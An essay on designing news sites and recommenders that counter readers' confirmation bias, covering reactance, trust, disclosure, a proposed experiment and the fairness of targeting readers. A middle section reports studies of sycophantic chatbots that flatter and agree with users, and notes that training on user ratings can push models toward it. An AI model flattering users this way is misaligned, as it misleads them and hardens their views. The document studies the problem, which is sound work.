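In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn against whoever made the threat. In one early experiment, students who expected to choose a free record came to like one of the records more after learning it was no longer available. The effect should be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and the threat is more serious.

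The gate should therefore provoke the most reactance of the five designs, and the switch almost none. Silent reranking and silent rewording shouldn't provoke any until the reader finds out about them. But even a visible restriction doesn't always provoke reactance. In Rieger and colleagues' search experiments, most people left the hidden results covered, so the covers didn't make them want to see what was underneath. Perhaps people don't feel strongly about their freedom to read about school uniforms, or a button that removes the cover is enough to reassure them.

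Trust could also fall because people see bias in balanced material. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published a study in which pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television coverage of a massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each side thought the coverage favoured the other. The immigration reader might likewise think a balanced page was biased against her.

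A bias-aware page may not itself be balanced. If a site puts an article at the top of a reader's page because she disagrees with it, and she complains that the page is biased against her, she is right about the page. The site's operators can reply that the page balances what she read last month, but that is a good answer only if she knows the site is doing this and its record of her reading is correct.

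Third, a site can lose trust when readers discover what it has been doing. If a journalist reveals that the site has been silently reranking articles for a year, the reader learns that it hid its purpose from her. She now has a reason to doubt every page she saw that year, including the ones it left alone, so losing trust is a sensible response to new evidence. Silent designs probably reduce trust the least while they remain secret and the most once they are discovered.

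### Do readers mind more diverse news?

In 2010 Sean Munson and Paul Resnick gave people collections of political opinion pieces with different mixtures of agreeable and challenging items, and asked how satisfied they were. Some people sought diversity, while others were averse to challenge. The researchers also tried to make challenging collections more palatable by highlighting the agreeable items, which did not raise satisfaction overall, or putting them first, which seemed to lower it. A site therefore can't assume that careful presentation will win over readers who dislike opposing content.

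People also say they value diverse news more than their choices suggest. In *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems* (Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis, 2023), 117 people chose articles on climate, migration and veganism. They rated presenting and reading news from varied viewpoints as highly important. Each list had four articles, one of which differed from the rest in features such as tone and political perspective. The control group picked the differing article 8.8 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random clicking. A message appealing to social norms raised this to 23.7 percent. The differing article may have been duller, and the researchers did not report whether people were happier or trusted the site more after the message.

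Modre and colleagues also cite a more encouraging experiment by Lucien Heitz and colleagues, in which users responded at least as well to a recommender designed for diversity as to one designed around their preferences. Diverse recommendations were associated with more tolerance of opposing views.

The largest recent evidence is the months-long experiment by Stray and colleagues on Facebook, Reddit and X. They asked people whether, on each platform in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Across all five algorithms, the combined score worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

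Two algorithms accounted for most of this. Add News worsened the score by 0.068 standard deviations and Challenging Stereotypes by 0.064. If the scores followed bell curves, someone with the Add News feed would report a worse experience than someone with an ordinary feed about 52 percent of the time. This effect is very small, but so was the fall in polarization that Add News produced. Another algorithm, which moved constructive posts up and insults down, reduced polarization about as much without significantly worsening people's experience. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility without making the site less pleasant.

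The researchers don't know why the two algorithms did worse. Opposing or negative material can be unpleasant, but both algorithms also added posts from accounts people didn't follow and may have displaced posts they valued. The survey measured participants' general trust in other people, which rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but not their trust in the platform. Participants also didn't know which feed they had, so their answers can't show how readers would react to open interference.

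### Why people trust chatbots that agree with them

Research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, gives more direct evidence about trust. Most of it compares an agreeable chatbot with one that pushes back, which is close to comparing an ordinary product with a bias-aware one.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Those who used the sycophantic chatbot gave it trust ratings 8 to 9 percent higher, were 13 percent more inclined to use it again, and came away more convinced that they had been in the right. Most people would dislike being judged as harshly as the other group was, so the experiment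 doesn't show how much trust a fair-minded chatbot would lose.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

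That suggests people can recognise the value of being challenged, but political discussions may be different. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested chatbots on subjects such as gun rights and abortion. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Their reaction seems similar to that of the students who watched the Beirut coverage, except that both kinds of chatbot really were taking sides, and people noticed only when a chatbot disagreed with them.

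A system may lose readers' trust even without deliberately disagreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, including whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with different versions of a recent OpenAI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. In a separate test of agreement with users' stated views, where 50 percent would be neutral, that version agreed 55 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the same model without special instructions.

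Users rated the accurate version 3.73 out of 5 for trust and the ordinary model 4.26. They also found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful. Yet when simulated users pressed the models to accept wrong answers on a test of truthfulness, the accurate version finished with 82 percent of its answers right and the ordinary one with 60 percent. By Lee and See's standard, users put more trust in the wrong model, at least when it comes to resisting pressure. The comparison is imperfect because users rated policy discussions, while the accuracy test used factual questions.

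Naveed and Fain can't say whether users disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. The difference matters to designers because tone is much easier to fix. Rathje and colleagues attribute people's enjoyment of sycophantic chatbots to validation, and the hardening of their opinions to one-sided facts. If these effects have separate causes, a chatbot could tell the immigration reader that her concern for refugees is reasonable and then give her the best evidence on housing shortages, and she might not enjoy the conversation any less.

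### What this means for a company

A chatbot that challenges its users will probably get lower ratings than one that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues point out that training models on users' immediate reactions can make them more sycophantic. If a company uses the ratings to improve its chatbot, the chatbot could therefore stop challenging people without anybody at the company deciding that it should.

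Still, lower ratings don't necessarily drive people away. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people assigned to the neutral and challenging chatbots were not significantly more likely to quit than those assigned to the sycophantic one, though everyone could earn a bonus for finishing. In Naveed and Fain's study, discussions with the accurate version lasted about as long as those with the other versions. Versions told to be extra sycophantic did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, which suggests that a company can give up extreme flattery without lowering its ratings.

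Flattery can also reduce trust once people notice it. In about 1.3 percent of the ChatGPT discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust. One complained, "I can't trust its evaluation". The share is small, but users who hadn't noticed the flattery couldn't have reported losing trust because of it.

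The most promising business is probably to sell to readers who want their views challenged. Ground News, a Canadian company, sells subscriptions to an app that can show readers which way their reading leans. The app resembles the switch, and its customers have little reason to feel coerced. It will do less for people who would never subscribe, and a general news site that wanted to reach them would have to accept some loss of approval.

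### Telling readers, and being found out

The effect of disclosure on trust depends on what is disclosed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a sycophantic chatbot and varied the banner above the conversation. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on trust. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong" lowered trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, and made people less inclined to return.

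However, they were no less influenced by it. Neither banner reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the conflict. So trust can fall to a more deserved level while the influence stays the same. A bias-aware site therefore shouldn't judge whether it has influenced readers by how much they say they trust it.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that people trusted news less when it was labeled as AI-generated, even though they didn't judge the articles less accurate or fair. Listing the sources behind an article largely eliminated this loss of trust.

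Admitting to personalisation may damage trust more if the site has guessed something about the reader. In research on advertising, Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John found that people consider it less acceptable for a company to use information it has inferred about them than information they have stated. Revealing unacceptable practices made the adverts less effective, but on a site people trusted, revealing acceptable ones made them more effective. This is another reason for a bias-aware system to ask readers for their views. Telling a reader "You told us you support more immigration" should reduce trust less than "We worked out that you support more immigration".

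An explanation can help most when something unwelcome has happened. In René Kizilcec's study of an online course, students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless it explained how it had worked out the grade. Too much detail lowered their trust again. A reader who finds an article she dislikes at the top of her page is in a similar position, and a one-sentence reason might do more for her trust than a full account of the algorithm.

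Exposure does seem to reduce trust more than disclosure. In thirteen experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted others less if those others disclosed using AI, and less still if a third party exposed it. The experiments concerned people and organisations that used AI in their work, not software that countered anyone's opinions. Nobody seems to have measured trust in such software before and after its exposure. The angry reaction on Reddit to the r/changemyview experiment fits the pattern, but fake identities made that deception unusually bad.

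Even if a site would lose twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure, it might still choose secrecy if it cares only about its reputation, because the loss from disclosure is certain and exposure might never happen. At that ratio, secrecy loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. If the chance is one in five each year, the cumulative chance passes one half in the fourth year. Self-interest may therefore be enough to keep an established newspaper honest, but not a start-up whose owners expect to sell it in two years.

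### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody seems to have tested whether imposing views on people makes them feel coerced and whether that feeling lowers their trust. The sycophancy studies show that people trust a disagreeing chatbot less, but they didn't measure whether anyone felt coerced, so people may have disliked what it said. Stray and colleagues imposed changes on people's feeds but didn't measure perceived coercion or trust in the platform.

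A good test would keep the articles the same and vary only how much control readers have over them. Volunteers would install a browser extension for two months, knowing that it might alter their news pages and that the researchers would explain the details afterwards. In a questionnaire at the start, the researchers would ask, among many other things, whether the volunteers would like to see more articles that challenge their views. They would then randomly divide the volunteers into five groups.

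| Group | What happens to the page |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing |
| Unfamiliar | Articles appear on subjects the reader doesn't usually follow |
| Imposed | Labelled opposing articles appear, and she can't stop them |
| Imposed, with an off button | The same articles appear, and she can stop them |
| Asked | The same articles appear only if she agrees first |

The researchers would measure perceived coercion with questions about choice and control adapted from the MacArthur coercion study. They would measure trust in the site's competence and trust in its intentions separately, since coercion should mainly damage trust in its intentions. They would also record who kept the extension after the payments stopped.

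Comparing the unfamiliar group with the imposed group would show whether readers object to opposing views in particular or to any disruption of their page. The researchers would measure the effect of asking readers by comparing the imposed and asked groups, using only people who had said at the start that they wanted to be challenged. Otherwise the asked group would look better just because the people who agreed were keener. They could also make the labels less accurate for a random half of each group that received them, to test whether readers trust the system less when it deserves less trust.

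The off button is the most informative part of the design. If hardly anyone presses it, the two imposed groups will have seen nearly the same articles, and any difference in trust between them must come from one group knowing it could stop. That difference might be small. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all, fewer than took part in Stray and colleagues' experiment. If the button made readers feel less coerced but trust fell as far with it as without it, the articles themselves would be causing the loss of trust, and asking for readers' consent wouldn't restore it.

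## Which readers are affected most, and is that unfair?

A site could keep its readers' trust on average and still treat some of them much worse than others. Krämer and colleagues' last worry was that interventions would fall hardest on people with particular ways of thinking or particular politics. That could happen in four ways:

- More people in one group read one-sidedly, so the software flags more of them.
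- The detector makes more mistakes about one group, so it wrongly flags more of them.
- People in one group respond differently to the same article, for example by hardening their views.
- The same article hurts some readers more. An argument for lower immigration may only annoy the immigration reader, but a friend of hers who came to the country as a refugee may take it as an argument that she should not be there.

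Better engineering can fix only some of this. A perfect detector would end the wrongful flags, but it would do nothing for the refugee.

### Does thinking style matter?

The most direct evidence about thinking style comes from the 2025 news-feed study by Boonprakong and colleagues. Their 42 participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants also gave their opinions on 27 policies, which placed them on a scale from conservative to liberal, and said how much they cared about abortion, same-sex marriage and vegetarianism.

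For each of the three topics, participants ranked eight headlines by how much they wanted to read them, read the eight posts, wrote down what they remembered, and rated how reliable, clear and sensible each post was. The researchers then measured how much these responses depended on whether participants agreed with a post. They concluded that agreement had more influence on people who were less reflective, more strongly political or more interested in the topic. They suggest that platforms could aim media-literacy training and other safeguards at less reflective and strongly political users, identified by their online behaviour or a questionnaire.

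Some of the statistics behind this are wrong. To compare more reflective people with less reflective ones, the researchers estimated the influence of agreement (β) in each group and tested whether the two estimates differed. The usual test is:

Z = (β_high − β_low) / √(SE_high² + SE_low²)

SE is the standard error, which measures how uncertain each estimate is. A Z above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. The paper's formula also divides each squared standard error by the number of observations in the group, but a standard error already accounts for that number, so dividing by it again makes Z far too large.

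| Comparison | Printed Z | Recalculated Z |
|---|---|---|
| Judging posts: more v. less reflective | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| Judging posts: more v. less liberal | 63.9 | 2.7 |
| Judging posts: more v. less interested | 65.9 | 2.4 |
| Ranking headlines: more v. less liberal | 52.1 | 2.3 |
| Ranking headlines: posts with a stronger v. weaker stance | 41.0 | 1.9 |

The difference between more and less reflective people in judging posts disappears. Agreement influenced the 14 less reflective people and the 27 more reflective ones almost equally, with estimates of 2.96 and 2.83. The differences by political leaning and interest shrink a lot but remain significant.

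The researchers' main models don't use the faulty formula. They are also a better guide because they use each person's exact score instead of splitting people into two groups. In these models, reflection does make a difference to how people judged posts (p = 0.003) and what they remembered (p = 0.005). But the researchers ran 18 such tests, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below 0.0028. Both results narrowly miss that threshold, while the results for political leaning and interest in the topic meet it. Two other measures of careful thinking in the same study predicted no bias in any of the tasks.

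The memory result is also strange. Less reflective people remembered posts that opposed their views better than posts that supported them, whereas confirmation bias in memory should produce the opposite.

Even the results for political leaning may be weaker than they seem. The models assume that agreement influences everyone with the same score to the same degree. If people with the same score differ in this, the models greatly overstate how much evidence 979 ratings from about 40 people provide about types of people.

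The other problem is how the researchers scored agreement. They rated each person's attitude from 1 to 7 and multiplied it by +1 for a text in favour and −1 for a text against. Since the scale has no negative half, a firm opponent of same-sex marriage would get a positive agreement score for a text supporting it. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their finding about liberals may partly reflect the unsurprising fact that liberals liked liberal posts more than other people did. They report that the scores correlate closely with a version centred on zero, but a close correlation is easier to get when most participants favour abortion rights and same-sex marriage.

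Only two of the 42 participants scored zero or below on a scale where positive scores are liberal. "Strong political beliefs" therefore meant strongly liberal ones, and we can't tell from this study whether strong conservatives are more or less biased. We can't tell from the 2023 sensor experiments either, because most of their participants leaned left.

It is still plausible that people with strong opinions and a lot of interest in a subject rely more on those opinions. But a system that targeted them would mostly select readers who care about the subject, including those who know it best. The immigration reader, who runs a refugee charity, would be among the first it selected.

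### Two more studies of biased readers

Shi and colleagues, who compared a simulated debate with arguments in two columns, also used a questionnaire to sort participants into low, medium and high groups by how inclined they were to favour information that confirmed their views. Each step up was associated with about 1.7 percentage points less attention to opposing arguments. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference.

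The researchers say the debate had a "buffering effect" on the most biased people, but this result is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.085 and 0.15 on their two measures of attention. The estimates also suggest that the debate closed the gap between the most and least biased people mainly because the least biased paid less attention to opposing arguments. If the researchers numbered the levels of bias from 1 to 3, which fits the averages they report, the least biased people gave about 58 percent of their attention to opposing arguments in the columns and the most biased gave about 51 percent. In the debate, all three groups gave about 52 percent.

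A study of fact-checking seems to show a much larger divide between readers. Tanaka, Inuzuka and colleagues (2023), in *Who Does Not Benefit from Fact-checking Websites?*, asked 506 people in Japan to rate the accuracy of claims about Covid-19, 20 of which were false. Participants then saw a page of 43 headlines labelled true or false and had to click on at least five. They could read a correction by clicking on a false claim.

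For each participant, the researchers calculated how many corrections of that person's false beliefs he or she would have opened by clicking at random. For someone who believed *a* of the false claims and clicked on *b* of the *n* headlines, the expected number is *ab*/*n*. Someone who believed seven and clicked on ten of the 43 would be expected to open about 1.6. They put everyone who opened fewer than expected into a "fact-avoidance" group, which contained 43 percent of participants.

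Random clicking would produce a figure similar to the 43 percent. The person in this example counts as an avoider if she opens fewer than 1.6 corrections, which means one or none. If she clicked at random, that would happen about 48 percent of the time. Some participants probably did avoid unwelcome facts, but we can't use the 43 percent to estimate how many. Overall, participants opened 27 percent of the corrections that contradicted them and 25 percent of those that confirmed what they already thought.

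The study also does little to help a site identify the avoiders. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test didn't predict who they were. Within the avoiding group, people who found meaningless but grand-sounding sentences profound tended to avoid more, though this explained only 2.4 percent of the variation. Tanaka and colleagues warn that their index is not suitable for assessing individuals, which a bias-aware system would have to do.

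### Do opposing views backfire on conservatives?

The best-known evidence that the effect depends on readers' politics is a 2018 Twitter experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week and offered them money to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

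The backfire effect of opposing views was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, which doesn't by itself show that the two groups differ. The groups also read different messages. Perhaps the liberal account was more irritating, and a better selection of liberal posts would have done no harm.

Backfire may happen because very distant opinions repel people. Araújo (2026) simulated this in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, using opinions from −1 to 1. In the model, people online move towards opinions less than 0.3 from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from anything further. A platform that ignored people's opinions when choosing posts pushed almost everyone to one extreme or the other. A platform that favoured similar opinions polarized people more slowly, because it rarely showed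 them anything that repelled them.

When Araújo removed the repulsion, the results reversed. Random exposure brought people together, and a preference for similar opinions kept them in separate camps. If distant opinions repel some real readers but not others, showing everyone the other side could calm some and radicalise the rest. But Araújo describes the evidence for repulsion as mixed. Some studies of social networks over time support it, while laboratory experiments have found little sign of it.

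Later research has mostly failed to find backfire. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 issues, and none reliably made people believe the false claim more. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence against their views on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, and found no group whose views moved away from the evidence. Most of these tests involved a single brief exposure, so they don't directly contradict Bail's result after a month of partisan messages. Ro'ee Levy ran a more comparable experiment with opposing outlets on Facebook and found no detectable effect on opinions.

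The months-long feed experiment by Stray and colleagues allows a direct comparison between the parties, though none of its five algorithms set out to counter each person's views. These are the average effects of all five, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Democrats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.026 | −0.032 |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.050 | −0.015 |
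| Telling true headlines from false ones | +0.047 | −0.147 |

Hostility fell by about the same amount in both groups, which is encouraging. The decline in people's experience was concentrated among Democrats. The result for news headlines is more worrying, because it suggests that the algorithms left people outside the Democratic party knowing less about the news. The average across all participants did not show this.

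The difference between the groups on headlines remains statistically significant after a correction for the 24 comparisons the researchers made by party, race and sex. However, their model seems to assume that without the algorithms, both groups' scores would have changed in the same way between surveys. Each survey used new headlines, and if the later ones were easier for Democrats, some of the apparent effect would come from the choice of headlines. The difference needs further checking before anyone attributes it to the algorithms.

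### Whom does the software misread?

Laboratory sensors work less well on some bodies than on others. EEG electrodes need good contact with the scalp, which is hard to get through thick, tightly curled hair or braids. Dark hair and skin absorb more of the light that blood-oxygen sensors rely on. Skin conductance also differs on average between Black and white participants. In a 2022 review, the neuroscientists Kate Webb, Arthur Etter and Jasmine Kwasa argued that these problems lead researchers to exclude Black people from their samples.

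A detector trained on such samples will have the least data on the people the equipment fits worst. Some of this is fixable. For example, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University have designed electrodes that sit between cornrows. But researchers also need to test a detector on enough people to find out whether it works for each group, and the five-person EEG study was too small for that.

A news site would use clicks and writing instead, which have different weaknesses. In 2013 the computer scientists Raviv Cohen and Derek Ruths found that published methods for guessing Twitter users' politics had reported accuracies nearly 30 percent higher than one could expect for ordinary users. Researchers had tested the methods largely on politicians and people who openly declared their politics. A site's software is therefore likely to make more mistakes about readers with mixed or mild opinions, who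 also need correction least.

Software that learns from patterns will also tend to misclassify people who don't fit them. A detector that relied on religion, which helped GPT-4o guess people's parties, could easily mistake a devout Democrat for a Republican, show her more Democratic opinions, and label them as the other side's. This might happen repeatedly to people who disagree with most members of a group they belong to.

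Sites that avoid guessing readers' opinions can still be unfair to writers. A site that moves insults down the feed, for example, needs software to recognise them. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as other tweets. A site that used such a classifier to calm its discussions would wrongly push some Black users' posts out of sight.

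### One rule, two groups

Software can affect groups unequally even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose a site has 1,000 progressive and 1,000 conservative readers, and its rule for all of them is to show opposing articles to anyone when at least 85 percent of the immigration articles they open favor one side. Suppose also that the readers who meet this threshold are exactly those with strong opinions about immigration, 400 of the progressives and 200 of the conservatives. Software that detected these readers perfectly would show opposing articles to twice as many progressives as conservatives, though nobody intended to treat the two groups differently.

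Now suppose the detector is right about 80 percent of the people in each group, whether or not they have strong opinions.

| | Progressives | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with strong opinions | 400 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 160 |
| All flagged | 440 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 27% | 50% |

Progressives still get more interventions, but an intervention is much more likely to be a mistake when the reader is conservative. The detector is equally accurate for both groups, but more conservatives lack strong opinions, so it wrongly flags more of them.

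### Which kind of equality?

Both groups could complain about this site. Whether either complaint is justified depends on what the site ought to equalise.

If fairness means equal treatment, the site is fair, because a progressive and a conservative with the same reading history get the same response. One advantage of this standard is that the site doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to. But whoever writes the rule can still favor one group by choosing the subject. If progressives tend to have stronger opinions about immigration and conservatives about gun control, a site that applies its rule only to immigration will mostly counter progressives' views.

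Fairness could instead mean equal error, but error can be measured in more than one way. The detector wrongly flags 20 percent of the readers without strong opinions in each group, which seems fair. But it seems unfair when we look only at flagged readers, because the detector is wrong about 27 percent of the progressives and 50 percent of the conservatives.

A similar dispute broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that software generally can't meet both standards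 unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same rate of whatever it predicts. So if a news site's readers differ in how strongly they hold their opinions, the site has to say which of its detector's errors it has equalised, rather than simply promise that the detector is equally accurate for everyone.

Equal benefit is the standard that best fits the purpose of a bias-aware system, since its defenders justify the interference by the good it does. A site would meet this standard if, for example, both groups became less hostile or better informed by the same amount. But few studies are big enough to measure benefits by group, and in those that are, the results may differ from one benefit to another, as they did for hostility and knowledge in the feed experiment.

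Equal benefit can also be a bad goal. The simulated debate seems to have narrowed the gap between more and less biased people mainly by reducing the attention that the less biased gave to the other side. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it doesn't seem to help anyone.

How much these unequal effects matter depends on the design. A conservative who gets a labelled article by mistake can easily scroll past it, so a site with visible labels can probably use one rule for everybody and check regularly that it doesn't wrongly flag one group much more often than others. The same mistake is worse for her with the gate or silent rewording. A site using either design should have to meet a much higher standard of accuracy for every group, and no detector tested so far would meet it.

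### Arguments against a reader's own standing

Same-sex marriage is a convenient topic for experiments because people are for it or against it. Suppose a woman married to another woman reads mostly articles in favour of it. A site that applied the same rule to every topic would flag her and show her arguments that the law should not recognise her marriage. A straight woman with the same reading history would get the same articles. The site would be treating the two women equally, but only the first would be reading about her own family and not just a policy.

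The married woman probably also gains less from the articles, because she is likely to have heard the case against her marriage many times, perhaps from her own relatives, while the straight woman may never have had to think about it. So the intervention is harder on the woman whose marriage is being debated, and she benefits less from it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 2012 that people need assurance that they will be accepted as equal members of society, and that hate speech undermines this assurance. A polite article against same-sex marriage isn't hate speech, and Waldron did not think the law should protect people from being offended. Still, the woman might feel less sure of her place if a site picked such articles for her every morning on the grounds that she reads too much in favour of her own rights.

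Exempting minorities from the system would create other problems. To do it automatically, the site would have to find out who is gay or who came to the country as a refugee, and that information can be more sensitive than how they vote. An exemption could also be condescending, because many people in minorities disagree with each other about politics, and some want to know what their opponents are saying so that they can answer it.

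A site could instead leave out debates about whether a group should have the same basic rights as everyone else. But people disagree about which debates those are. Many opponents of abortion think the debate is about the rights of the unborn, while many supporters think it is about the rights of women, so both sides might want it left out. The simplest solution is to let any reader turn off opposing articles on a subject without giving a reason. The married woman could then avoid arguments about her marriage and still get opposing articles about taxes.

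### Is it fair to target the most susceptible?

There is a good argument for treating readers unequally on purpose. Schools give extra reading lessons to children who have fallen behind, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the other children. If some people are much more prone to confirmation bias, and so easier to mislead, it seems fair to give them more help. Targeting also bothers fewer of the other readers. In the example above, showing opposing articles to all 2,000 readers would bother 1,400 people without strong opinions, but showing them only to readers flagged by the site's imperfect detector would bother 280 of those people.

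The comparison with schools holds only if the site can tell who needs help. Unlike a reading test, which measures reading, the Cognitive Reflection Test measures performance on trick questions, many of which require arithmetic. Shane Frederick, who introduced it in 2005, found that men scored higher than women on average. A site that used a cut-off score might flag more women, and probably more people who are bad at maths, even if they read the news as carefully as anyone else. The recalculated results from the news-feed study are too weak to justify using one.

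The extra lessons also have to work, and Boonprakong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how effective personalised interventions would be. They cite a study by Rieger's team that found no significant effect of reflection on how well such interventions worked. If the same warning works about as well for reflective and unreflective people, there is little point in finding out how reflective each reader is.

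Targeting would also require the site to keep a record of which readers are easiest to fool. Fraudsters and political campaigns would pay for such a list, and a leak would most harm the people the system was meant to protect. A reader might also never find out that a site had classified her as unreflective, whereas parents usually know that their child is getting extra lessons and can discuss it with the school.

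Targeting the most susceptible readers could be fair if the site had a valid test for identifying them, the intervention helped them, and they could refuse it. No system tested so far comes close to meeting these conditions. In the meantime, a site could test its labels and media-literacy lessons on less reflective volunteers, keep the versions that help them most, and offer those to everyone. Most of the benefit would then go to the people who need it, without the site having to identify them.
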